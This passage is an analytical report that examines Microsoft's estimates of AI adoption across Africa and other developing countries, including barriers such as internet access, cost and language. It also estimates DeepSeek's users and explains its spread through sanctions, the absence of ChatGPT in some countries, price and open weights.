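Pooling also hides differences that are probably large. Ghana and Burkina Faso are in the same West African group, but judging by the figures in the technical paper, about 69% of people are online in Ghana and only 18% in Burkina Faso. The paper's estimate for Nigeria implies that 22% of Nigerian internet users use AI. At that rate, AI User Share in the first half of 2025 would have been about 15% in Ghana and 4% in Burkina Faso, instead of 8.7% in both, so Ghana may already have been well above 10%.

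### Smith's explanation

On another Davos panel that week, Smith traced the divide to the colonial era, when the colonial powers built railways in Africa and India to move troops and extract minerals but never built power plants for the population (transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees*, 2026). Smith said Africa still needs more electricity and data centers, and that AI will narrow the economic divide only if someone builds them.

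This history may help explain why electricity is scarce across the continent, but it does not explain why AI use differs so much between African countries today. Britain ruled both Zambia and Kenya, and about a third of people in each are online, but AI User Share in late 2025 was 12.3% in Zambia and 8.1% in Kenya.

Smith proposed four remedies:

- Governments should pay for training, which costs much less than data centers. Training their own employees first creates demand that attracts private investment.
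- Universities should train more data scientists. Africa has one for every 14 in Europe, which is about one for every 28 after adjusting for population.
- Neighboring countries should combine their demand, so that one data center can serve six countries.
- Development banks should provide capital where private companies are not building.

On the GZERO Media panel, Smith again urged governments to move to the cloud and use AI, and suggested a data center in Kenya to serve several East African countries (*Africa's AI future*, 2026). Microsoft sells cloud services to governments, so it would benefit if they followed this advice. The advice could still be right, but much of it is about building an AI industry rather than helping people use chatbots that already run on servers elsewhere.

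Smith has also long argued that more basic needs come first. At Davos in 2024, he said that talking about AI all the time did the Global South "a tremendous disservice" while many people there lacked electricity, devices and internet connections, GZERO Media reported.

### Electricity

About 700 million people have no electricity, Smith said in a speech in India in February 2026 (Digital Watch, *Keynote-Brad Smith*, 2026). Most of them live in sub-Saharan Africa. A person without power at home could still use AI on a phone charged at a shop or from a small solar panel, but using a computer is impractical.

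Electricity cannot be the whole explanation, because many more Africans are offline than lack power. For example, a Rwandan minister said at Davos in January 2025 that 70% of the country's population had electricity and 95% lived within reach of a 4G mobile network, according to Digital Watch's *AI* (2025). Yet only about 35% of Rwandans are online, according to the technical paper's figures. Even if everyone without electricity is offline, another 35% of the population has power but does not use the internet. Some of them are young children, but many must be adults who have 4G coverage and either can't afford to use it or don't want to.

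### Internet access, devices and cost

The World Bank estimates that 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa, roughly two thirds of the population, are offline. It lists affordable devices, better connections and reliable power among the things the region needs before AI can spread.

Low incomes make almost any price a barrier. The UN Broadband Commission's target is for a basic internet plan to cost less than 2% of average monthly income. Based on the technical paper's GDP figures, that would be about $3.25 a month in Kenya, $1 in Malawi and 32 cents in Burundi. A $20 monthly chatbot subscription would cost 12% of GDP per person in Kenya, compared with 0.3% in the United States. Most chatbots have a free version, so the phone and the data are probably the larger obstacle for most people.

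### Skills

At Davos, Arancha González Laya, a former Spanish foreign minister, said that 1.5 billion adults worldwide lack digital skills and three billion people have no internet access, according to GZERO Media's *AI and the new world order* (2026). The first number is probably too low if the second is right, because well over half of the people offline are likely to be adults, and few of them can have learned digital skills without going online.

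This overlap makes it hard to separate the effects of skills and access. Training mainly helps people who already have a phone and an internet connection.

Africa's software developers almost certainly use AI, and they can build products for others, but they are too few for their own use to affect national figures much. According to Boston Consulting Group figures cited by IT-Online, Africa had an estimated 4.7 million developers in 2024, and the number had grown by 21% a year since 2019, faster than in any other region. They still make up only about half a percent of Africa's working-age population.

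### Languages

Africans speak around 2,000 languages, and most of these make up very little of the text that AI models learn from. Many Africans also read English, French, Portuguese or Arabic, which the models handle well. Poor language support most affects people who read only a local language, who are also more likely to be poor and offline.

Microsoft argues that language holds back AI use. In its announcement of the first *AI Diffusion Report*, it writes that countries such as Malawi, where people mostly speak a language with little digital text, use AI less even after adjusting for GDP and internet access.

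Malawi is a poor example because its figure is a pooled estimate for Malawi, Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique. People in these four countries speak very different languages, so the estimate provides almost no evidence about Malawi's. The technical paper also appears to contradict the claim. It puts AI use among Malawi's connected population at 45.8%, slightly above France's 45.5%. That number is no more reliable, but it shows that the same data can make AI use in Malawi look either low or high compared with other countries.

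Models are improving in some African languages. Microsoft points to rising scores on MMMLU, which tests models on the same knowledge questions in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. It publishes only the average for all 14, so it is unclear how much models have improved in those two. Swahili is widely spoken in Kenya, but AI use there has not surged as it did in South Korea. Kenya's AI User Share rose by 11% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, less than the 18% rise worldwide.

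### Is access the main obstacle?

Misra and colleagues conclude that limited internet access helps explain low AI use. Among people who were connected, AI use averaged 23% in the 15 low-access countries they examined and 20% elsewhere.

The country table in the same paper shows the opposite. AI use among connected people averages 21% in the 15 countries with the lowest internet access and 23% in the other 94 countries with figures. The averages in the text may come from an earlier version of the data, since the text also puts Guatemala's figure at more than one in four, while the table has 23.8%. The difference is small in both the text and the table, so there is little support for the claim that connected people in countries with low internet access use AI more than connected people elsewhere.

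The data still support a weaker claim, that people who are online in these countries seem to use AI almost as much as people online elsewhere, even though the countries are much poorer. But only seven of the 15 countries are African, and those seven differ a lot. The table below includes three of them (Zambia, Kenya and Rwanda) and three African countries with better access. The first two columns of percentages are figures from the first half of 2025 or are calculated from them.

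| Country | People online | AI use among the connected population | AI User Share, late 2025 | AI User Share, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 77% | 25.3% | 21.1% | 23.1% |
| Egypt | 73% | 17.0% | 13.4% | 14.8% |
| Morocco | 91% | 11.6% | 10.9% | 11.7% |
| Zambia | 34% | 34.1% | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| Kenya | 36% | 21.7% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| Rwanda | 35% | 17.2% | 6.3% | 7.2% |

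Internet access explains most of the difference in AI use between Kenya and South Africa. If Kenya had had South Africa's internet access in the first half of 2025, and its internet users had still used AI at their actual rate, its AI User Share would have been 16.6% instead of 7.8%, closing about three quarters of the gap. Access also explains why Egypt is ahead of Kenya, since online Egyptians appear to use AI less than online Kenyans.

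But access does not explain why Morocco, which has the best internet access of the six, has less AI use than Zambia, or why Zambia's AI User Share is almost twice Rwanda's. Other possible causes include differences in jobs, schooling or prices, or an error in Microsoft's adjustments for computers and phones, but nobody has published an explanation.

Wider access might also raise AI use by less than the figures for connected people suggest. Those figures are too high wherever many children are offline, and people who come online later may use AI less than those already online.

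### Why the pooled countries cannot settle the question

Misra and colleagues rightly exclude countries with pooled estimates from this comparison, because some of the figures the paper's table gives for those countries are absurd.

Burundi's pooled AI User Share is 6.37%, and about 11.6% of its people are online. Dividing the first by the second gives 55%, which would put Burundi well ahead of France. The same calculation gives Uganda 66%, the highest figure in the world, above Singapore's 61%.

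The error comes from dividing a regional rate of AI use by a national rate of internet access. The 6.37% is an average for eight East African countries, some of which have far better internet access than Burundi. In countries with very few internet users, the share of those users who use AI therefore appears extremely high. In Ghana, which has much better access than most of its group, the share appears low, at 12.7%.

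Microsoft's data cannot show whether access, demand or something else is the main obstacle to AI use in the 29 countries with pooled estimates, where about two thirds of Africans live.

### Surveys that find more use or interest

A survey in the *Digital* series from the agency We Are Social found that 97.5% of online adults in Kenya had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the world. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) contrasts this with Microsoft's figure of 8.7%.

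The survey covers only people who are online, which explains part of the difference. But if 36% of Kenyans are online and 97.5% of them use AI, then about 35% of the population uses AI, four times Microsoft's figure of 8.7%. For Microsoft's figure to be right, only about 24% of Kenya's internet users would be using AI.

The survey figure is probably far too high for Kenyan internet users in general, because people who answer online surveys tend to use the internet a lot. Respondents asked about any "AI tool" may also count features inside search engines and messaging apps that Microsoft excludes. Microsoft's figure could easily be too low, because the company does not directly observe AI use on phones. The World Bank's estimate for ChatGPT is lower still, at 4.7% of internet users in lower-middle-income countries, the group that includes Kenya. These estimates differ too much to give even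 a rough figure for Kenya.

Interest in AI seems to be high. allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026) reports that young adults surveyed in ten African and South Asian countries were generally more optimistic than their Western peers about what AI could do for their work and social lives. This fits the view that a lack of interest is not the main problem. But people can be hopeful about a technology they can't afford or have no use for yet, so optimism is a poor measure of how many would use AI if they had access.

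### What governments and companies are doing

Most of the announced projects concern skills, languages and data centers. Fewer deal directly with the cost of getting online, which is probably the larger obstacle.

Kenya's government has expanded a partnership with Microsoft to offer AI and digital skills training in all 47 counties (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Expands Microsoft Partnership to Scale AI and Digital Skills Training*). The training could help Kenyans who are online but do not use AI. However, about two thirds of the population is not online and would need an internet connection first.

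IT-Online describes language as one of the most critical barriers to AI use, and one that is often overlooked. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab is working with the Masakhane African Languages Hub on LINGUA Africa, a project to produce datasets, models and tools for African languages. The project could make AI useful to people for whom today's chatbots work badly, though it will take time to reach them.

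Microsoft says in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (February 2026) that it invested more than $8 billion in data centers serving the Global South in its last fiscal year. That total covers India, Mexico, South America, Southeast Asia and the Middle East as well as Africa. Sub-Saharan Africa has only 0.6% of the world's data-center capacity, according to the World Bank, which recommends that countries share the high fixed costs. Strive Masiyiwa, founder of the African technology company Cassava Technologies, argued at Davos that the real shortage is investment.

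The World Bank places more emphasis on what it calls "small AI", cheap tools built for one task that need little bandwidth or computing power. It reports that such tools are already improving education, health care, farming and logistics in Africa. A nurse or an agricultural adviser with one phone could use them to help many people who are offline, and Microsoft's figures would not count those people as users.

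Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said on the same Davos panel as Smith that $15 billion would be enough to connect every African citizen, business and state institution to the internet. That is about $17 for each of the 900 million people who are offline in sub-Saharan Africa. It might pay for part of the network, but it would not buy everyone a smartphone or cover years of mobile data. Rwanda already has 4G almost everywhere, but most of its people are still offline.

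## How many people in developing countries use DeepSeek?

Microsoft's estimates imply that DeepSeek has about 140 million users in China and perhaps 30 million in all other developing countries combined. Even in Belarus, where it has more than half the chatbot market, fewer than 5% of working-age people use it. In Ethiopia, about 1% do. These figures are rough because Microsoft has published DeepSeek's market share in some countries but not its number of users, and has not explained how it measures that share.

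### DeepSeek's share of the market

In its January report, Microsoft put DeepSeek's share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It mapped other countries in bands, from 5% or less to more than 25%. Microsoft described use as low in North America and Europe, and minimal in Israel and South Korea.

*DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, an Associated Press (AP) article on ClickOrlando, gives figures for more countries. DeepSeek had around 25% of the market in Iran, 23% in Syria, and 11% to 14% in many African countries, including Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger.

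The Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* also relies on Microsoft's research but gives higher figures for Africa, with 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. The two outlets may have received data for different months. The newspaper also charts the ten countries where DeepSeek's share is largest, which are, in order, China, Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran, Syria, Turkmenistan, Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Eritrea.

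DeepSeek has more than half the market only in China and Belarus, and its share is no higher than 18% in any African country. Desmarais overstates these results in the Euronews article *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, writing that DeepSeek is surpassing American models in many developing nations.

### From shares to people

Multiplying DeepSeek's market share by AI User Share gives a rough estimate of the percentage of working-age people who use DeepSeek. In Belarus, 8.4% of working-age people used AI in late 2025 and DeepSeek had 56% of the market, so about 4.7% used DeepSeek. The table uses the Financial Times' figures for DeepSeek's market share in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.

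| Country | DeepSeek share | AI User Share, late 2025 | Working-age people who use DeepSeek | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 16.3% | 14.5% | 140 million |
| Belarus | 56% | 8.4% | 4.7% | 0.3 million |
| Russia | 43% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3 million |
| Cuba | 49% | 6.1% | 3.0% | 0.2 million |
| Iran | 25% | 10.7% | 2.7% | 1.7 million |
| Syria | 23% | 7.1% | 1.6% | 0.2 million |
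| Zimbabwe | 17% | 7.6% | 1.3% | 0.1 million |
| Ethiopia | 18% | 6.8% | 1.2% | 0.9 million |

With AP's lower range, the Ethiopian figure falls to between 0.7% and 1.0%, or roughly 600,000 to 700,000 people.

The seven countries other than China together have about 7 million DeepSeek users. In the Financial Times' chart, Eritrea is tenth, behind Zimbabwe, so DeepSeek's share must be 17% or less in every country outside the top ten. Microsoft's figures imply about 430 million AI users in the Global South outside China. Even if 17% of them used DeepSeek, that would be about 73 million people, and the higher shares in countries such as Russia and Iran would add only a few million. So by Microsoft's figures, China has more DeepSeek users than all other developing countries combined.

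The real number outside China is probably well below that limit. If DeepSeek has 12% of the market across Africa and 4% in other developing countries, except those in the table, it has about 30 million users outside China, a third of them in Africa. The 12% and 4% are guesses based on AP's African figures and Microsoft's claim that DeepSeek use is 2 to 4 times as high in Africa as in other regions.

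Microsoft doesn't define what it means by saying that DeepSeek use is higher in Africa than in other regions. The other regions can't include China, where DeepSeek's 89% share would raise any regional average above Africa's. The claim is probably about market share, and it may not hold for the percentage of people who use DeepSeek. Because a much larger share of Americans than Ethiopians use AI, DeepSeek would need only 4.3% of the American market to be as common among working-age people there as in Ethiopia. A 4.3% share would still put the United States in the lowest band on Microsoft's map.

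### What the share measures

These conversions assume that Microsoft's share is a share of people rather than visits. Microsoft refers readers to the technical paper for its methods, but there Misra and colleagues explain only how they estimate the total number of AI users, not how to divide those users among services.

The difference can be large. Suppose 100 people in a country use AI, of whom 60 use DeepSeek and 60 use ChatGPT, so that 20 use both. DeepSeek then reaches 60% of AI users, which is the right figure for the conversion. If Microsoft instead divides DeepSeek's 60 users by the two services' combined total of 120, DeepSeek's share is 50% and the conversion gives too few people. If Microsoft counts visits, and DeepSeek's users visit twice as often as ChatGPT's, DeepSeek's share is 67% and the conversion gives too many.

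Some of the national shares also come from very little data. Russia and Iran, where Microsoft's telemetry is limited, are among the six countries with the highest shares. Ethiopia and Eritrea have the same pooled estimate of AI use, yet Zimbabwe is between them on the Financial Times' chart, so the lab must have given each its own DeepSeek share. Estimating DeepSeek's share takes more data than estimating AI use, because only the AI users in the sample count. If the lab observed 100 AI users in a country where DeepSeek's true share was 15%, its estimate could easily be from 8% to 22%.

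The estimate for Ethiopia has another weakness because it multiplies a national DeepSeek share by a regional rate of AI use. If Ethiopia's own rate of AI use were 3%, only about 0.5% of working-age Ethiopians would use DeepSeek.

Microsoft's data also come mostly from computers, while most Africans go online by phone. DeepSeek could be more popular on phones than on computers, because it is the default chatbot on some Chinese phones. But many Africans have WhatsApp, which has Meta's AI assistant built in. Microsoft counts visits to Meta AI's website on Windows devices, so it would miss people who use the assistant only in WhatsApp on a phone.

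### Doubao and the 89% figure for China

Doubao, which Microsoft doesn't count, has far more users in China than DeepSeek. 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) reports a ranking of AI apps by monthly users for the first half of 2026 from QuestMobile, a research firm that tracks app use in China. 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026) gives QuestMobile's figures for how much each person used the apps in September.

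| App | Monthly users, first half of 2026 | Uses per person, September 2026 | Minutes per person, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 382 million | 72.0 | 132.5 |
| Qwen | 167 million | under 20 | – |
| DeepSeek | 130 million | 65.9 | 136.7 |

DeepSeek has 19% of the three apps' combined users, so 89% is far too high for its share of the Chinese market in 2026. It was probably too high for 2025 as well. In web traffic data for May 2025, about 31% of Chinese AI visits went to chatbots that Microsoft doesn't count. If DeepSeek received 89% of the rest, it had about 61% of all visits.

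Doubao's absence explains at most part of the difference. Microsoft's list includes Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot, under its older name, Tongyi Qianwen, and DeepSeek has only 44% of the two chatbots' combined users. Timing may be part of the reason, since Alibaba relaunched its app under the Qwen name only in November 2025.

DeepSeek's users also return much more often than Qwen's. Multiplying each app's users by its uses per person gives DeepSeek more than 70% of the two apps' combined uses. This calculation mixes figures from different months, but it suggests that Microsoft's 89% is more plausible as a share of visits than of people.

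Leaving out Doubao has less effect on the estimated number of DeepSeek users. Suppose 20 of 100 people use DeepSeek and another 30 use only Doubao. Then 50% of people use AI, and 40% of those AI users use DeepSeek. If Microsoft can't see Doubao, it finds that 20% of people use AI and that all of them use DeepSeek. Multiplying the two percentages gives 20% either way, because leaving out the people who use only Doubao lowers the first and raises the second by the same factor.

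Microsoft's estimates imply about 160 million AI users in China in early 2026, but TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) reports that QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of AI apps there in May. The two sources nearly agree on DeepSeek, however. Microsoft's figures imply 140 million users, and QuestMobile's ranking gives 130 million. Some of that agreement may be luck, since QuestMobile counts monthly users of phone apps and Microsoft's estimates start with data from computers.

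The same reasoning applies in countries such as Russia, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. If Microsoft misses Russians who reach ChatGPT through a VPN, its figure for Russia's AI User Share will be too low and its figure for DeepSeek's share there too high. The two errors would roughly cancel, so the estimated number of Russian DeepSeek users would be about right, even though the 43% share would overstate DeepSeek's lead. But the errors don't cancel fully where the lab has blended a country's AI User Share with the global average or pooled it with its neighbours'.

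### DeepSeek and its rivals in late 2026

DeepSeek seems to have kept most of its Chinese users but missed much of the market's growth. Its audience in the first half of 2026 was about the same size as Microsoft's figures imply for late 2025, while the number of people using AI apps in China rose by 85.4% in the year to May, TechNode reports.

Between June and September 2026, DeepSeek's average number of uses per person rose by 5.8% and its average time per person by 9.5%, according to 金融界. Doubao's averages fell by 6.1% and 7.8%, and DeepSeek overtook it in minutes per person. These increases don't necessarily mean that DeepSeek is becoming more popular, because an app's averages also rise when occasional users leave. QuestMobile concludes that the contest to sign up new users is nearly over and that the apps now compete for frequent use, as 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次*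 (2026) also reports.

Other Chinese chatbots have less loyal users. In September, Tencent's Yuanbao averaged 38.7 uses per user and Moonshot's Kimi averaged 26.2. Qwen is doing better in office software, a market that grew by 84.4% between July and October to 193 million monthly users. Qwen's office product led with 46.7 million of them, ahead of WorkBuddy with 36.7 million and Doubao's office product with 19.3 million, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026).

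It is much less clear what has happened outside China. Microsoft gave no DeepSeek shares in the May edition, and 凤凰网 mentions none in its summary of the September edition. Microsoft's published figures therefore can't support any claim that DeepSeek's share in Africa has risen or fallen during 2026.

Web traffic provides only a loose check on the earlier figures. In Liu and colleagues' data for April 2025, DeepSeek and all other services except ChatGPT together received 23% of visits. Thirty million DeepSeek users would be about 4% of the AI users outside China in Microsoft's report. That is consistent with the traffic data, but so is a number several times larger or smaller.

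### People who use the models through other products

Counts of chatbot users miss people who use a Chinese model inside another product. In Uganda, a service called Sunflower gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. It runs on Qwen, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026). Microsoft doesn't count a farmer as an AI user for using Sunflower, because the service isn't on its list and using it doesn't involve visiting Qwen's website.

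Tencent added DeepSeek's R1 model to Yuanbao in February 2025, so people in China could use it without opening DeepSeek's app. More people must therefore use DeepSeek's models than use its chatbot, but nobody knows how many more.

Among developers, Qwen appears to be the more important Chinese model. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) reports that developers have published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Google's models are second with 83,000. These counts don't show how many people use the modified models, because some can have far more users than others.

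Developers can also change models more easily than most people change chatbots. Munga writes that Sunflower's developer has used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work, partly because its smaller versions need less computing power and fit on phones. A popular African product built on a Chinese model today may therefore run on an American one next year without its users noticing.

### Does DeepSeek narrow the adoption gap?

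There is little sign so far that DeepSeek is helping developing countries catch up with richer ones in AI adoption, although AP reported that its growth there "could narrow the gap." If DeepSeek were narrowing the gap, AI use should be growing unusually fast where DeepSeek's share is highest. The table compares the first half of 2025 with the first quarter of 2026.

| Economy | DeepSeek share | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Rise in points | Relative growth |
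|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 25% | 9.6% | 12.6% | 3.0 | 31% |
| Belarus | 56% | 7.6% | 9.6% | 2.0 | 28% |
| Russia | 43% | 7.6% | 9.5% | 1.9 | 25% |
| Zimbabwe | 17% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 1.6 | 23% |
| Ethiopia | 18% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 1.2 | 19% |
| Cuba | 49% | 5.7% | 6.7% | 1.0 | 18% |
| Syria | 23% | 6.7% | 7.5% | 0.8 | 12% |
| China | 89% | 15.4% | 16.4% | 1.0 | 6% |
| Global North | – | 22.9% | 27.5% | 4.6 | 20% |

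In percentage points, all eight countries fell further behind the Global North in AI adoption. In relative terms, adoption grew faster than in the North in four of them and more slowly in the other four. Adoption did not grow faster in countries where DeepSeek had a larger share, and it grew least in China, where DeepSeek's share was largest. China's low figure may be another result of leaving out Doubao, and Ethiopia's is a regional average, but the other six countries show no clear pattern either.

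The fast growth in Russia and Belarus probably has causes other than DeepSeek. AI use rose by about 25% in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan over the same period, though none of them is among the ten countries where DeepSeek's share is largest. South Korea, where Microsoft describes DeepSeek use as minimal, grew by 43%, more than any other country.

This comparison could miss an early effect, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and the table starts with the average for the following six months. The best evidence of one comes from China, where Misra and colleagues found that AI use rose from 8% to 20% after the launch, while use in the United States stayed at around 25%. China's rise would have added almost 3 percentage points to the average for the Global South.

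But some of the new Chinese users may already have used AI. Someone who switched from Doubao to DeepSeek in February 2025 would have looked to Microsoft like a first-time AI user, because Microsoft could see use of DeepSeek but not Doubao. Misra and colleagues attribute the rise to DeepSeek without discussing this possibility. They also don't publish a similar before-and-after comparison for any other developing country, so readers can't assume that DeepSeek had the same effect elsewhere.

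Outside China, DeepSeek has too few users to have done much to narrow the gap in AI use between the Global South and the North. Thirty million people are about 0.9% of the Global South's working-age population, excluding China. Even if none of them would otherwise have used AI, DeepSeek would have raised the rate of AI use there by less than 1 percentage point, while the gap was about 11 points in late 2025. Many would presumably have used another free chatbot where one was available. DeepSeek could make more difference in places such as Cuba and Iran, where people have fewer alternatives, but these countries are too small to change the average for the developing world.

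## Why did DeepSeek spread in these countries?

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in any of the six countries where DeepSeek's share is highest, which is probably the main reason for DeepSeek's success there. This can't explain its spread in Africa, where OpenAI offers ChatGPT in every country. Microsoft also credits DeepSeek's free chatbot, its open weights, and promotion by Huawei, a Chinese company that makes telecom equipment and sells cloud computing. The evidence for these explanations is weaker.

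### Where American chatbots are unavailable

In June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* omitted China, Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Syria but included the next four countries in the Financial Times' chart. Google's list of places where developers can use its Gemini models omitted the same six countries and included the same four.

| Country | DeepSeek share | ChatGPT, June 2026 | Gemini for developers, June 2026 | Likely reason for absence |
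|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | No | No | Company policy and Chinese censorship |
| Belarus | 56% | No | No | Company policy |
| Cuba | 49% | No | No | US embargo |
| Russia | 43% | No | No | Company policy |
| Iran | 25% | No | No | US sanctions and company caution |
| Syria | 23% | No | No | US sanctions, then company caution |
| Turkmenistan | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Ethiopia | 18% | Yes | Yes | – |
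| Zimbabwe | 17% | Yes | Yes | – |
| Eritrea | – | Yes | Yes | – |

OpenAI and Google don't explain these omissions country by country, so the reasons in the table are inferences. Voidly's *AI is blocked two ways* (2026) distinguishes companies that turn users away from governments that block the connection. In most of the six countries, the companies' refusal is enough to explain why ChatGPT is missing.

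In China, both happen. The United States has no general ban on trade with China, so American companies stay out largely by choice. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic, which makes Claude, cites legal, regulatory and security risks. It argues that authoritarian governments can force companies to share data and that Chinese firms could use Claude to improve their own models. In September 2025 it extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the change could cost Anthropic a few hundred million dollars in revenue.

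The absence of American products helped Chinese AI companies in general. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) credits it with spurring the growth of models from Alibaba and Baidu. The absence of American products therefore explains why people in China use a Chinese chatbot, but not why so many chose DeepSeek.

OpenAI was already keeping Russia off its list of supported countries while Russia was still considering restrictions on foreign AI, so Russian law does not explain why ChatGPT is missing there. In March 2026, Osborn reported for Reuters that the government had proposed powers to ban or restrict ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But the law firm Denuo (2026) writes that the version the lower house of parliament adopted in July no longer included a ban on cross-border AI.

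Belarus seems to be similar. In *Belarus Banned?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user writes that ChatGPT worked there without a VPN for almost half a year before OpenAI banned the account. This is only one person's report, but it suggests that OpenAI, rather than the Belarusian network, blocked access.

### Iran and Syria

The United States has broad sanctions on Iran, but they include an exception for internet communication. The U.S. Treasury (2022) widened this exception through a permit called General License D-2 and added it to its permanent regulations in May 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Amends the Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024). The exception still seems to be in effect. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, suspended permits for activities such as academic exchanges and sports in August and September 2026, but its list of suspensions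 does not include this one.

It is less clear that a chatbot qualifies, since the exception is for communication and a chatbot is not mainly a way to contact other people. *The Right to Science Under Siege* (Jafarbeklou, 2026) argues that companies go further than the sanctions require because the legal risk is high and Iran would bring them almost no revenue. In tests from Tehran in December 2025, Gemini displayed a message that the country was not supported. OpenAI's site could load, but Iranians could not register because it did not accept Iranian phone numbers.

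Jafarbeklou also describes long internet blackouts in Iran in 2026. One began on 8 January, and another had lasted more than 70 days by mid-May, so it must have started by early March. Yet Microsoft reports that Iran's AI User Share rose from 10.7% in late 2025 to 12.6% in the first quarter of 2026. People may have used AI between the blackouts, but such a large rise that quarter is hard to explain and raises a question about Microsoft's data.

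American chatbots remained unavailable in Syria long after the main legal barrier had gone. The United States ended its sanctions program on 30 June 2025 but kept Syria on its list of state sponsors of terrorism until 24 August 2026, according to OFAC's *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026). Gemini became available in Syria 16 days later, according to Deeb's *Google Gemini now directly accessible in Syria without VPN* (2026). Syria's communications ministry attributes the earlier absence to sanctions against the former regime, but the timing suggests that the terrorism listing, or caution on Google's part, also kept Gemini out.

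Some users regained access to Microsoft's app store in the same month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Microsoft Store returns to Syria amid easing limits*, though Microsoft did not say why. OpenAI was slower, and in August 2026 a developer was still asking in the forum thread *OpenAI availability in Syria* why the company blocked Syrians after sanctions had ended.

DeepSeek's 23% share in Syria dates from after American sanctions ended but before American chatbots became available there. If the lack of competition explains that share, the share should have fallen since September 2026. Microsoft has not published a newer figure.

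### How much the absence of rivals explains

By the estimates in the previous section, the six countries have about 145 million of DeepSeek's roughly 170 million users in developing countries (85%), but 140 million of those are in China. The other five have only about 5 million of the very roughly 30 million users outside China. The absence of American chatbots therefore explains why DeepSeek's share is highest in these countries much better than it explains where most of its users outside China are.

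People in these countries also had other choices. DeepSeek had 43% of the Russian market even though Russians could use the local chatbots Alice and GigaChat, both of which Microsoft counts. DeepSeek's quality and the publicity around R1 probably helped, but Microsoft has no data on why people preferred it to local chatbots.

A VPN can get around some restrictions. But according to *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI may suspend accounts used from unsupported countries, and it blocks users who pay with a card from one of them. People can use DeepSeek's chatbot without a VPN or a foreign card.

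### Price

Microsoft argues that DeepSeek removed cost barriers, saying that Western models require credit cards or paid upgrades. This is misleading, because ChatGPT and Gemini both have free versions. Microsoft's source is an online comparison of DeepSeek and ChatGPT, not a study of why people chose one over the other.

DeepSeek had an advantage at first. When it released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI offered its comparable model, o1, only to paying subscribers. OpenAI gave free users a limited reasoning model at the end of that month but still capped their use. Someone who relied on a chatbot for hours of study or work could reach those caps quickly.

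That advantage has since shrunk. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced unlimited text chats for free users, according to عكس السير's *«OpenAI» تلغي قيود الرسائل النصية في «ChatGPT» المجاني* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also earning more from advertising, which it had extended to 89 countries, including Pakistan, by October. If limits on free use were a major reason people chose DeepSeek, its share should now be falling where ChatGPT is available.

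EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* goes further than Microsoft and treats cost as the deciding factor in emerging markets. The national shares do not fit this well. A $20 subscription is a lot of money in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal, but none of them is among the ten countries with the highest DeepSeek shares.

Sanctions are part of the reason DeepSeek's free access mattered in Iran. Jafarbeklou points out that Iranian banks are cut off from SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments, so researchers can't pay for many foreign services even when those services are open to them. A chatbot with no paid tier avoids this problem.

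DeepSeek was much cheaper for developers. In late 2025 it charged African companies about 94% less than ChatGPT to process requests, according to ADF Magazine's *China's DeepSeek Chatbot Expansion in Africa Raises Alarms* (2025). The magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, does not specify which models it compared. DeepSeek and OpenAI each sell several models at different prices, and those prices change often, so the 94% is only a rough guide to the difference at that time.

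Cheap access for developers also does little to explain Microsoft's figures, which leave out people who use DeepSeek's models only through another company's app.

### Open weights

The MIT License lets a company sell a product built on R1 as long as it keeps the copyright notice. The company downloads the weights and installs software to run them on its own or rented computers. It can then train the model further on local examples, such as farmers' questions and good answers in Hausa, which usually takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch. Finally, the company connects the model to a website or messaging app.

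The full R1 needs expensive hardware. Its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1,130 gigabytes, enough for the model and many users' conversations, but typically costs several hundred thousand dollars.

DeepSeek also released six smaller versions of R1, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The one with 7 billion takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card, but it is much less capable than the full R1. DeepSeek made these smaller versions by training Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers, so an African startup that runs "DeepSeek" on one graphics card is running an adapted Qwen or Llama.

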